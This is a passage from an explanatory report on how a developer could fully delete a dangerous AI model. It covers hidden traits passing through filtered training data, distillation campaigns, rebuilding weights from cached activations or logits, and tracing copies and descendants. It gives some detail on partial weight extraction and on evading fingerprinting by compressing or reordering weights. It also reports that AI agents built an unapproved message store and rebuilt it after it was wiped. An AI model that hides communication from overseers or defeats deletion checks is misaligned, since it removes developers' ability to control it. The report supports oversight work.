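The result also depended on the system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the user's question. The 50.4 per cent figure came from using Qwen's standard prompt in both training and testing. When the researchers left the prompt out of the test, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent. When they used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT at both stages, it reached 97.9 per cent at rank 8. So a test under one prompt could miss a trait that the student shows strongly under another.

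These results may not apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues studied only open models.

### Whether to keep a cleaned dataset

Subliminal learning matters most if the developer deleted the model because of how it behaved. A tendency to deceive users might pass through a filtered dataset in the same way as a liking for wolves. In that case, the developer shouldn't use the dataset to train any model derived from the same base model. Erasing the base model and the other models derived from it would remove most of the models that could pick up the trait.

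This result is a weaker reason to worry that a dangerous skill could be recovered. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, which a small change to the weights could plausibly produce. Hacking into a network takes many separate pieces of knowledge, which lists of numbers seem unlikely to carry.

The ordinary transfer of reasoning that Anthropic reported is a larger concern for skills. Removing every mention of viruses from a set of worked scientific solutions leaves the reasoning in place, and a student model could learn from it whether or not it shares the deleted model's base. A dataset of short customer-service replies would be less worrying.

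The developer can test a dataset before deciding whether to keep it. It could fine-tune one copy of the strongest available base model on the cleaned text and another on similar text from an unrelated source, then compare the two on the dangerous capability. If the first copy is clearly better, that is a reason to erase the dataset. A small gap is reassuring only for now, because a stronger base model might gain more from the same text. If the test recovers the capability, the developer must also delete the dangerous new model.

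### Text that outsiders have already collected

A developer that erases its own archives still can't erase copies of the model's output it doesn't know about. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies had concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning, so the text was probably much more useful for training than an average customer log.

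Later campaigns were larger. These are the counts that Anthropic published in September:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Not every exchange produced a training example. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The counts are also Anthropic's own, and the company uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. But Google and OpenAI also reported such campaigns in February, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models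 since 2024, as Exame reported in *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

The text can spread beyond the company that collected it. Anthropic says that some services reselling access to Claude save their users' exchanges and sell them, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts. It also says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and kept at least some of the answers. Even a cooperative customer may therefore not know who else has a copy.

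Hiding a model's reasoning only partly protects it. Claude returns a coded reference that Anthropic's system can use later in the conversation to look up the full reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the references back into the original reasoning.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence suggesting that better defences had cut the amount of data collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* describes this as a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens extracted. The defences reduce what outsiders can collect from now on but don't affect what they already have. Even a 99 per cent cut to Alibaba's campaign would have left about 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number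 of samples that DeepSeek used to train R1's student models.

A developer has a much better chance of erasing a model's generated text if it never releases the model. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. If a developer discovers a dangerous capability during internal testing, most of the text should still be on its own systems or with a known group of testers. Once the model has been sold to the public for a few months, the developer should assume that other companies have enough of its text to train on.

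## Can the weights be rebuilt from cached activations or output probabilities?

In principle, someone could calculate a model's weights from a large enough record of its activations, but nobody appears to have rebuilt a large language model this way. Researchers have recovered only the last layer of commercial models from output probabilities alone. A large cache is more likely to help someone train a replacement than recover the original weights.

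### Why developers store activations and logits

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, represents each token as a list of numbers that passes through its layers. Each layer calculates an adjustment and adds it to the list. Each layer also uses the list to calculate a "key" and a "value", which let the model look up information about earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Servers save the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them for every new token.

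Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give the size of this cache for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. Each layer has four sets of keys and values, with 256 two-byte numbers in each key and each value:

2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 139,264 bytes per token

The cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 1.4 GB. Servers usually discard it soon after the conversation ends, though some move it to disk to reuse long prompts.

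Researchers who study how models work internally may keep activations much longer. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports collecting 10 million sets of activations of each type, mostly from the middle layer of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes small networks that predict the output of part of a layer from its input. Training them requires both the input and output activations. Developers can also use stored activations to train monitors that check for signs of misuse.

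Developers store logits mainly for distillation, so that they can run the teacher once and train several students from the results. A full set of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 200 kB per position, according to *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026). *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) estimates that the full probabilities for 1 trillion tokens would take 128,000 TB for Llama 3. To save space, developers often keep only a sample. With 64 sampled tokens per position at three bytes each, 100 billion positions fit in 19.2 TB.

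Another way to save space is to keep the teacher's final activations and recalculate the logits during the student's training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sending these activations to the machines that train the student, which hold a copy of the teacher's last layer. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same approach. A developer that deletes the teacher should check those machines too, because the copied layer is part of the teacher's weights.

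### Solving for one layer

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a tiny layer has two inputs and one output:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a model computes an output by multiplying two inputs by their weights and adding the results. If one token has inputs of 1 and 2 and an output of 8, the weights could be 2 and 3, or 4 and 2, or many other pairs. A second token with inputs of 3 and 1 and an output of 9 leaves only 2 and 3. But if the second token's inputs had been 2 and 4, its output would have been 16 and would have added no information, because those inputs are double the first pair.

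The same method works for a full-size matrix. If X contains the inputs for many tokens, one token per row, and Y contains the outputs, then Y = XW, and the least-squares solution is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The number of independent tokens has to be at least the number of inputs, and extra tokens help to average out rounding errors. An input width of 16,384 therefore requires at least 16,384 token positions, or roughly 12,000 words of English.

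If the matrix also has 16,384 outputs, it contains 268 million weights. The inputs and outputs for 16,384 tokens take up about 1.1 GB at 16 bits, and solving for the weights takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations, which one GPU can do in seconds. If a developer had stored the inputs and outputs of every matrix for enough tokens, restoring every matrix in the example model with 1 trillion weights would take less than a billionth of its training compute.

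*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov et al., 2026) proves a similar result for simple networks in which each layer multiplies by a matrix, adds constants and applies a fixed function. If that function is smooth and reversible, someone with every layer's activations can undo it and solve for the weights one layer at a time. This works, with negligible exceptions, once the number of inputs exceeds the width of the widest layer. With only the final outputs, the paper's guarantee requires 2q + 1 inputs, where q is the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights and a maximum width of 10,000, that is about 2 billion inputs instead of 10,001. Even then, the guarantee is only that the outputs identify the network, and it doesn't provide a practical way to calculate the weights.

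### Why real caches are harder to use

Developers rarely store both the input and output of every matrix. A typical research cache contains only the running sum after each layer. Between one sum and the next, a layer multiplies by several matrices, mixes information between tokens and applies nonlinear functions, which can't be written as weighted sums. The cache therefore lacks the input, the output or both for every matrix inside the layer, so the least-squares formula doesn't apply.

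A cache of running sums can also be too small to contain the answer. Suppose the example model has 100 layers of 10 billion weights each, and its running sum is 16,384 numbers wide. One token then takes up

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 MB

and 20,000 tokens take up about 65 GB. That would be enough tokens to solve for a single matrix with known inputs and outputs. But each token supplies only 16,384 equations per layer, so 10 billion unknown weights require at least

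10¹⁰ ÷ 16,384 ≈ 610,000 tokens

At 3.3 MB each, these take up 2 TB, the same as the weights. A 65 GB file can't hold all the information in a 2 TB one. A rougher copy might need less space, since a 4-bit version of the model is a quarter of the size, but 65 GB is still well short of that.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee that anyone can solve them. Some networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so destroys information. Sarangi and colleagues proved that no finite set of outputs can exactly identify every ReLU network, though enough outputs can identify one approximately. They also have a result for stacks of attention layers, the part of a transformer that mixes information between tokens. This result requires specially designed inputs and leaves out the normalisation steps and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. For a width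 of 16,384 and 128 attention heads, their formula gives about 4.2 million of these inputs.

Many of the largest models are even harder to rebuild because they send each token through only a few of the alternative blocks, or experts, in a layer. If a layer has 256 experts and each token uses eight, an average expert processes one token in 32. Even a cache holding the inputs and outputs of every matrix would then need to cover about 520,000 tokens, and more for experts that the text seldom used.

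Activations are also partly redundant, so ordinary text supplies fewer independent equations than there are tokens. If two inputs always have the same value, the outputs reveal only the sum of their weights. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* found that attention outputs in the Llama model had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of their width, compared with about 90 per cent for the running sum. Rounding can hide the weakest directions completely. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found only 757 independent directions in the final activations of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a width of 768. All 768 appeared when the model ran at higher precision.

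A poorly determined direction may not matter for text like that in the cache, because the cached inputs hardly used it, but it could matter a great deal for other text. For example, a cache recorded during everyday conversations might not determine the weights that the model uses for virology.

A key-value cache alone doesn't solve the problem of missing values, because it contains the outputs of the key and value matrices but not their inputs. Qasim and colleagues explain that keys and values are the normalised running sum multiplied by these matrices, apart from a known rotation of the keys. Someone with both the running sums and the key-value cache for the same tokens could therefore use least squares to find the matrices, which make up about 4 per cent of the weights in Gemma 3 4B.

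Newer systems may keep more running sums. Qasim and colleagues propose saving one 5 KB running sum per token instead of 136 KB of keys and values, and *AnchorKV* (2026) describes saving it at selected layers. The server then needs the model's weights to recalculate the keys and values exactly, so these caches cannot replace the weights after a deletion.

### What output probabilities have revealed

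The last layer is easier to recover because no nonlinear step separates it from the logits, the scores it gives to every token in the vocabulary. It computes these scores by multiplying the final activations by a matrix. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width of the activations, so the scores can vary in only as many independent directions as the width. Similarly, each point on a flat sheet of paper in a room has three coordinates, but a few points are enough to locate the plane that contains all the others.

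Carlini and colleagues used this to measure the width of five OpenAI models through the company's public interface, and OpenAI confirmed that their figures were correct. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000 in queries, but they didn't extract it. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the extracted data afterwards.

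The researchers recovered the last layer multiplied by an unknown square matrix, so they knew the layer's overall shape but not its individual weights. After they allowed for that matrix, the average error was below 0.0007. They recovered nothing from the earlier layers and saw "no obvious methodology" for going further. In the example model, a last layer for 100,000 tokens would have 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16 per cent of the total.

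The concurrent paper *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width for under $1,000. The measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers suspected that faulty outputs had raised it and guessed that the true width was 4,096, a more common size. They also showed that the set of logits a model can produce identifies it, and that the full scores for a single token position were enough to tell one saved checkpoint from the next. They argued that knowing the width would not let a competitor fully recover the last layer or improve its own model.

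OpenAI and Google responded to Carlini and colleagues' work by changing their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The method relied on users being able to adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities. However, in April 2026, *What do your logits know?* reported that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still gave users scores for the 20 most likely tokens.

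These restrictions don't protect a developer's own archives. Full logits for 16,384 positions take up only 3.3 GB, and anyone with slightly more than that could recover the example model's last layer, up to the unknown matrix. If the archive also includes the final activations, they could recover the layer itself by least squares. A sampled archive of any size is much safer in this respect, because each position adds 16,384 unknown activations but only 64 scores to solve for them. The sampled scores can still help to train a student, as described earlier.

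*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested a way to work out most of the unknown matrix. Models normalise their final activations to a fixed length, which places them on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, whose shape can be used to refine a copy of that layer only. The method worked on a model with 1 million weights and a width of 64, but the computation grows with the sixth power of the width. A width of 16,384 would require roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ignoring constant factors, or about 4 per cent of the example model's training compute.

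### Attempts to recover the inner layers

Feed-forward blocks contain most of the weights in a typical language model. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) recovered close approximations of all or part of such blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They removed each block from its model, fed it inputs of their choice and recorded the outputs. On high-precision versions, the rebuilt blocks had median errors well below 1 per cent. In four tests at more ordinary precision, the errors were between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and no rebuilt block matched every stored weight.

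The method is hard to apply to a cache, which contains only the inputs that happened to occur. Shi and Fu compared the outputs for an input and its exact opposite, and for inputs that differed by tiny amounts. They also say that working out a block's responses from a complete model's final outputs "remains unsolved".

Other experiments give the researcher some of the weights in advance. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), several stages of the method use hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers, so the paper calls the results "assisted" extraction. It also warns that a rebuilt network can match the original's answers on a test without having the same weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that recovering all the weights was still impractical for models with billions of them.

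*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) tested a scheme that publishes a model's feed-forward weights in disguised form. The researchers recovered most of the original feed-forward weights for models of up to 13 billion weights, in under 10 minutes on an ordinary processor. A developer should therefore treat a file of disguised weights as a copy of the model unless it is properly encrypted.

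### Training a replacement layer by layer

Someone who wants only the model's abilities doesn't need its exact weights. They could train a new layer to turn one stored running sum into the next, and repeat this for every layer. The values missing from inside each layer wouldn't matter, because the new layer could compute the same result differently.

In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA used this kind of training to make a 51-billion-weight version of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They trained many alternative blocks separately, each to imitate one block of the original, on about 1 billion tokens. Small errors in early blocks can grow as they pass through later ones, so they then trained the assembled model. It kept 98.4 per cent of the original's accuracy on their tests. All the training used fewer than 50 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion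 for the original.

Bercovich and colleagues still had the original model, however. They used its weights to give new blocks a good starting point, and ran it to produce activations during training. Someone with only a cache would have to start from random weights or another model, and couldn't run the original to get more activations when the new layers made mistakes.

The cache would also have to be very large. At 3.3 MB per token, the example model's running sums for 1 billion tokens would fill 3,300 TB, more than 1,600 times as much space as the weights. If the method worked, training on them would restore the model with about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.001 per cent of the original compute, but few developers would have a reason to keep so many activations.

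In *Trust, but Verify*, Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2026) tested something closer to rebuilding a model from a cache. They recorded every layer's activations on a small set of training text, then trained replacement layers one at a time to match them. At some stages of training, the replacement matched or beat the model it imitated. But they copied the original's token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the model's input), and they used limited training data because they wanted to find poorly trained layers, not to reproduce a strong model. Beating a partly trained model doesn't show that the method could restore a finished one.

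*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) is even closer to the least-squares example. It describes removing layers from vision models and replacing each with a single matrix fitted to the layer's stored inputs and outputs. The rest of the model stays in place, so this can replace missing layers but doesn't show how to build a whole model.

A cache might be much more useful if a related model, such as an older checkpoint, also remains. The checkpoint could supply the starting weights for each layer, and cached activations from the final model could supply the targets. This might take less compute than finishing the original training, though nobody seems to have tested it on a large model.

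### Keeping some activations for research

Once a developer has deleted a model, nobody can record new activations from it, so safety researchers may ask to keep the old ones. Activations from a few thousand tokens of harmless prompts are far too little data for any method described here. The developer should be much stricter with full logits, caches that include both the inputs and outputs of the inner matrices, and running sums over hundreds of millions of tokens, especially if the text concerns the dangerous capability.

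Cached activations can also preserve the text that produced them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that a model's last-layer activations in principle contain the same information as the original text, but its method for recovering the text requires the model's weights. Deleting the weights therefore makes the text harder to recover, unless the researchers saved the prompts with the activations. Erasing those prompts would also make the cache less useful for training a replacement model, which has to learn which activations correspond to which text.

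## How can a developer find every copy and descendant?

A developer can find nearly all of a model's copies and descendants on its own systems if its software recorded each one when it was made. If the records have gaps, the developer can search its storage for files whose contents resemble the deleted model. This works well for compressed and fine-tuned versions, but not for a student, a model trained from random weights to imitate the deleted model's outputs. The developer can't find most copies on other people's machines.

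### Registries, logs and lineage graphs

The basic record is a registry of every weight file the developer knows about, with each file's location, owner and cryptographic hash. A hash is a short number, often 32 bytes long, that software calculates from a file's entire contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. The developer can therefore find identical copies, even renamed ones, by hashing every file in storage and looking for matches in the registry. It has to decrypt any encrypted files first, because the same weights encrypted with different keys have different hashes.

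Nobody can recover the weights from a hash, so the developer can safely keep the registry after the deletion. If an old backup tape turns up two years later, the developer can use the hashes to check whether it holds a registered file.

Access logs record which account opened a file and when. Transfer logs record how much data moved and where it went. Together they can reveal copies that nobody registered, if the developer keeps the logs long enough.

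To find descendants, the developer needs a lineage graph. Each model, checkpoint and dataset is a point on the graph, and arrows lead from each one to whatever somebody made from it. The search starts at the deleted model and follows every arrow forward, for example:

model A → 500,000 worked solutions → mixed training set → student B → fine-tuned version C

If an engineer forgets to record that the mixed set includes model A's solutions, the search stops at those solutions and misses everything after them, even if the records for B and C are perfect. It is safer for the training software to record these links automatically, since it can log which files a job opened and which it saved.

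Voluntary records of where models came from are poor. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lets people name the model theirs came from but doesn't require them to or check what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60 per cent of the site's models have no documented parent. A company can enforce stricter rules on its own staff, though researchers in a hurry probably still skip optional fields.

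### A copy that a hash search misses

Suppose a registry lists three copies of a model's final weights, each 2 TB. In March a researcher copies the weights to another cluster without registering the copy. In April she compresses it to 4 bits per weight so that it fits on fewer GPUs, saves the result as "baseline_v2" and deletes her 2 TB copy. In June the company decides to delete the model and searches for the registered hash:

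| File | Size | In the registry? | Hash matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master copy | 2 TB | yes | yes |
| Copy in a second region | 2 TB | yes | yes |
| Safety team's copy | 2 TB | yes | yes |
| baseline_v2 | 0.5 TB | no | no |

The search misses the compressed copy, which is probably still dangerous. The result looks reassuring because the search finds exactly the three files the company expected. A search for other 2 TB files would also miss the compressed copy.

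The access log for the master copy might help. It would show that the researcher's account read all 2 TB in March, with no new entry in the registry to explain it. If the log has expired, the company can still compare the weights themselves. Suppose four of the original weights are 0.31, −0.12, 0.47 and −0.28, and the compressed file has 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.3. A common measure of how alike two such lists are is cosine similarity:

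similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The similarity here is 0.9985, where 1 means that the lists are proportional. Four numbers could match this closely by luck, but half a million numbers from each of two unrelated models would typically give a similarity within a few thousandths of zero.

### Having fewer copies to find

The search is much easier if few people can make copies in the first place. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) describes five levels of security against increasingly capable thieves. Its recommendations are about theft, but several would also help with deletion:

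- At Level 1, the developer logs which account accessed the weights and when.
- At Level 2, it keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and stores the logs in a system that nobody can edit. Untracked copies may still exist inside the company, so the developer either blocks copies that break the security rules or regularly searches for them.
- At Level 3, which should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places. No more than 20 people can copy them. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and no third-party service has access.

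The researcher in the example could have made her copy at Level 2 on a suitably protected server. At Level 3 she would have needed approval, and the company would have had a record of it.

Such limits make models harder to debug and study. RAND notes that popular software for this work needs full access to the weights, which Level 3 allows only on an isolated computer or network. The experts it consulted disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

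RAND's 2024 report said that nobody could yet achieve Level 5 security, which is meant to resist the most capable governments. RAND's later report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, argues that developers could now use proven technology to build Level 5 facilities for running finished models, if they accept fixed software and very limited connections. A model that ran only in such a facility would leave few copies to find, but it would have been trained elsewhere. RAND has also extended its framework to the algorithmic insights behind models, which it considers harder to protect than weights because they are so widely distributed. Engineers would still remember those insights even if a developer found and deleted every file.

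Developers publish little about their own controls. In October 2024 Anthropic set out non-binding plans, many of which it said were already in place. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, and would need a reason, a hardware security key and a colleague's approval. Most research tools would work without direct access to the weights. The company would collect its main security logs in one place, monitor access to the weights and plant fake weights to catch intruders. The plans include an inventory of software but don't mention one for copies of weights.

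Even a careful inventory can miss a whole storage location. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an unapproved message store that AI agents set up inside a shared software service and rebuilt after a repair wiped it. OpenAI says it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the incident and is tightening access to weights in general, but it doesn't explain how it found all the copies to quarantine.

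### Comparing the weights

modelDNA is a tool that carries out the kind of weight comparison in the example. It was built for public models, but a developer could use the same method internally. It reads about half a million numbers for each type of matrix, always from the same positions, so that it can compare any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 MB of reading, instead of a 15 GB download.

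The tool also compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, the small lists of numbers that rescale activations, and singular values, which describe a matrix's overall structure and stay the same if somebody reorders its rows or columns. It combines these comparisons with the similarity of the samples to estimate the probability that one model came from the other. It reports a match at 90 per cent or above and treats anything between 50 and 90 per cent as unresolved.

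A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B, an open model, had a sample similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool would therefore probably have found "baseline_v2" if it could read the file format. It gave no result for most of another model's weights because of how the 4-bit file packed them.

Bin Adil and Aamir also tested the tool on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time, including for models with extensive further training. It reported no matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 94 per cent, and the highest it gave an unrelated model was 66 per cent.

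This is a small test. A tool that missed a fifth of all descendants would still find all 13 about one time in 18. The tool is also known to miss descendants that have a different number of layers from the original. It found no match for SOLAR, which its makers built by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Someone who wanted to hide a copy could also reorder its internal numbers without changing what the model does, which would defeat every comparison except the one using singular values.

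Merged models are easier to trace than one might expect. If y is a sample from the merged model, x₀ a sample from the base that the parents share, and x₁, x₂ and so on are samples from the parents, then

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

where each β is one parent's share of the mixture. Subtracting the base matters because the parents are nearly identical to one another, and only their differences from the base tell them apart. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published shares of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, the tool estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 per cent. It still wouldn't certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were too alike.

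The method can only divide a model's ancestry among the candidate models it is given. In one test without the true parent, it assigned a 44 per cent share to a grandparent. So a developer has to record a model's fingerprint before erasing its weights. A modelDNA fingerprint is about 1.5 MB, or 0.01 per cent of a 15 GB model. Keeping it is unlikely to help anyone rebuild the model, since RAND doubts that even 1 per cent of a model's weights would be useful to a thief.

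If each file took two minutes, a developer with 100 machines could fingerprint 100,000 model files in about a day and a half. Larger models would take longer. Converting old checkpoints into a readable format might well be more work than the comparison.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, can make a direct comparison of weights fail because the matrices no longer line up. Other methods run both models on the same text and compare their internal calculations. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes a method that compares how attention patterns change between pairs of contrasting prompts. All the pruned models in its tests had a similarity of at least 0.9879 with the original, even where weight-based fingerprints failed.

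But a useful test also has to reject unrelated models. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared AttnDiff and four other methods with their own method, TrFP. They used 56 models from seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones, and counted any similarity of 0.5 or more as a match. (PCS couldn't read the quantized models, so it had 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.)

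| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | activations | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | activations for chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | attention patterns | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

At this threshold, REEF would flag every language model a company owns. Part of the reason is statistical. Its similarity measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, while a corrected version gave 0.001. But even after the correction, seven unrelated models had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80 with one another. The same models with random weights averaged 0.46, so training on similar text seems to make models' activations more alike, whoever trains them.

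The comparison probably understates AttnDiff's accuracy. Its related pairs averaged 0.988 and its unrelated pairs 0.751, so a stricter threshold might have removed many of the false matches. A stricter threshold wouldn't fully separate REEF's related and unrelated pairs, because their scores overlap. Even with the corrected measure, one Qwen model scored as more similar to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version.

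TrFP ignores where the activations are and measures how they move. As a token passes through the model, each layer changes its running sum, h. For each of 200 texts, the method records the relative size of that change at every layer:

relative change at layer l = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ ÷ ‖hₗ‖

Here ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space. The method also records how this value differs from the previous layer's, and how far the running sum has moved from its starting point. Reordering the internal numbers changes none of these lengths. The method subtracts the average over all 200 texts, leaving only the model's particular reaction to each text, and then compares the results with the other model's.

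Further training barely affected TrFP's results. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with six models that other people had made by training it further, including on programming, mathematics and Chinese. TrFP gave similarities close to 1 for all six, while the similarities from both weight-based methods dropped clearly for some. TrFP also still worked on versions that developers had pruned from 7 billion weights to 2.7 and 1.3 billion. No independent group seems to have repeated these tests yet, and TrFP may not keep its perfect score on a set larger than the seven families tested.

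The related models in the test included merged and distilled ones. However, the distilled models counted as relatives of the family whose weights they had apparently started from, as DeepSeek's students did. TrFP therefore recognised the model each student started from, which may be unrelated to its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect distillation. To find distilled models, a developer depends mostly on its lineage graph.

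### Recognising a model by its answers

Some tests need only a model's outputs, so a developer can use them on a model that another company runs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated control models. The test then checks whether the suspect's next token matches the parent's more often than it matches the closest control's. For example, if the suspect matched the parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on only 480, chance probably wouldn't explain the difference.

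The developer has to choose the prompts and save the parent's answers before deleting it. The method also relies on fine-tuning changing a model only slightly. The test might also match a student to the teacher whose answers it learned to imitate, but it might match two unrelated models that had learned from the same public text.

A suspect model can have more than one relative. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether any candidate is unusually similar to the suspect, adds that candidate to a list, and repeats the test on the rest until none stands out. With a chosen level of confidence, say 95 per cent, the list should include every true relative among the candidates, but it will miss any relative the developer didn't think to include as a candidate.

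Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived quantization, and that most models kept them after fine-tuning on two other datasets. A student model would probably not learn the secret answer unless its training text included it.

A text watermark is more likely to carry over to student models. In a common design, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary in half, then makes the model slightly prefer one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the preferred tokens. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens. An unrelated model should choose the preferred half about 50 per cent of the time. If a suspect model chose it for 52 per cent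 of 10,000 tokens, the probability of a result at least that high by chance would be about 1 in 30,000.

This works only if the watermark was on when the model generated the text. A developer might watermark its public service but see no reason to watermark internal synthetic data, which is the text its own student models are most likely to have been trained on.

### Copies outside the developer's control

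Some outsiders may have the weights with the developer's permission, such as a cloud company that sells access to the model, a large customer that runs it on its own machines, or a safety evaluator that needs to fine-tune it. Each can create its own backups and descendants, so each has to do its own search, and the developer has to rely on what they report. The developer can at least record every recipient and make them agree in advance to keep records and erase the weights on request. Many evaluators and customers need only the model's answers, so the developer doesn't have to give them the weights.

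No registry lists stolen copies, though a developer may notice the theft. Large models take up terabytes, so an unusual transfer is easier to spot. But RAND warns that a thief might take only a 4-bit version, and that as little as a quarter of the weights could be dangerous if the model consists of separate experts. For a 2 TB model, a quarter of the 4-bit version is 125 GB, so an alarm set to detect a 2 TB transfer would miss it.

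The best-known leak involved Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta began offering the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file that people download in pieces from one another. Meta could ask websites to take down links, but no central server held the file, and nobody had a list of the people who had downloaded it. Programmers soon made 4-bit versions that ran on laptops, and a search for the original hashes would have missed them. RAND describes the leak of one of the most capable models of its time as irreversible.

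Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. The developer can still look for public descendants, for example to warn people about them. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. If each check took two minutes, 100 machines could check them all in about 40 days, but the search would not cover private drives or company servers.

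Even a strong match between two models' weights may not persuade the developer accused of copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually scored about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

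## What have companies had to certify when models were ordered destroyed?

Regulators have ordered several companies to destroy models built with data the companies had no right to use. These orders are the best public record of how companies formally confirm a model's destruction. In the American cases, someone at the company had to confirm the destruction in writing, under penalty of perjury. The deletion provisions didn't require a list of the destroyed files or an independent inspection.

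The orders differ from a safety deletion, such as the one Anthropic once promised, because the regulators objected mainly to how the companies had collected or used people's data. The known models recognised faces or scored customers, and none was a large language model.

### Three American orders

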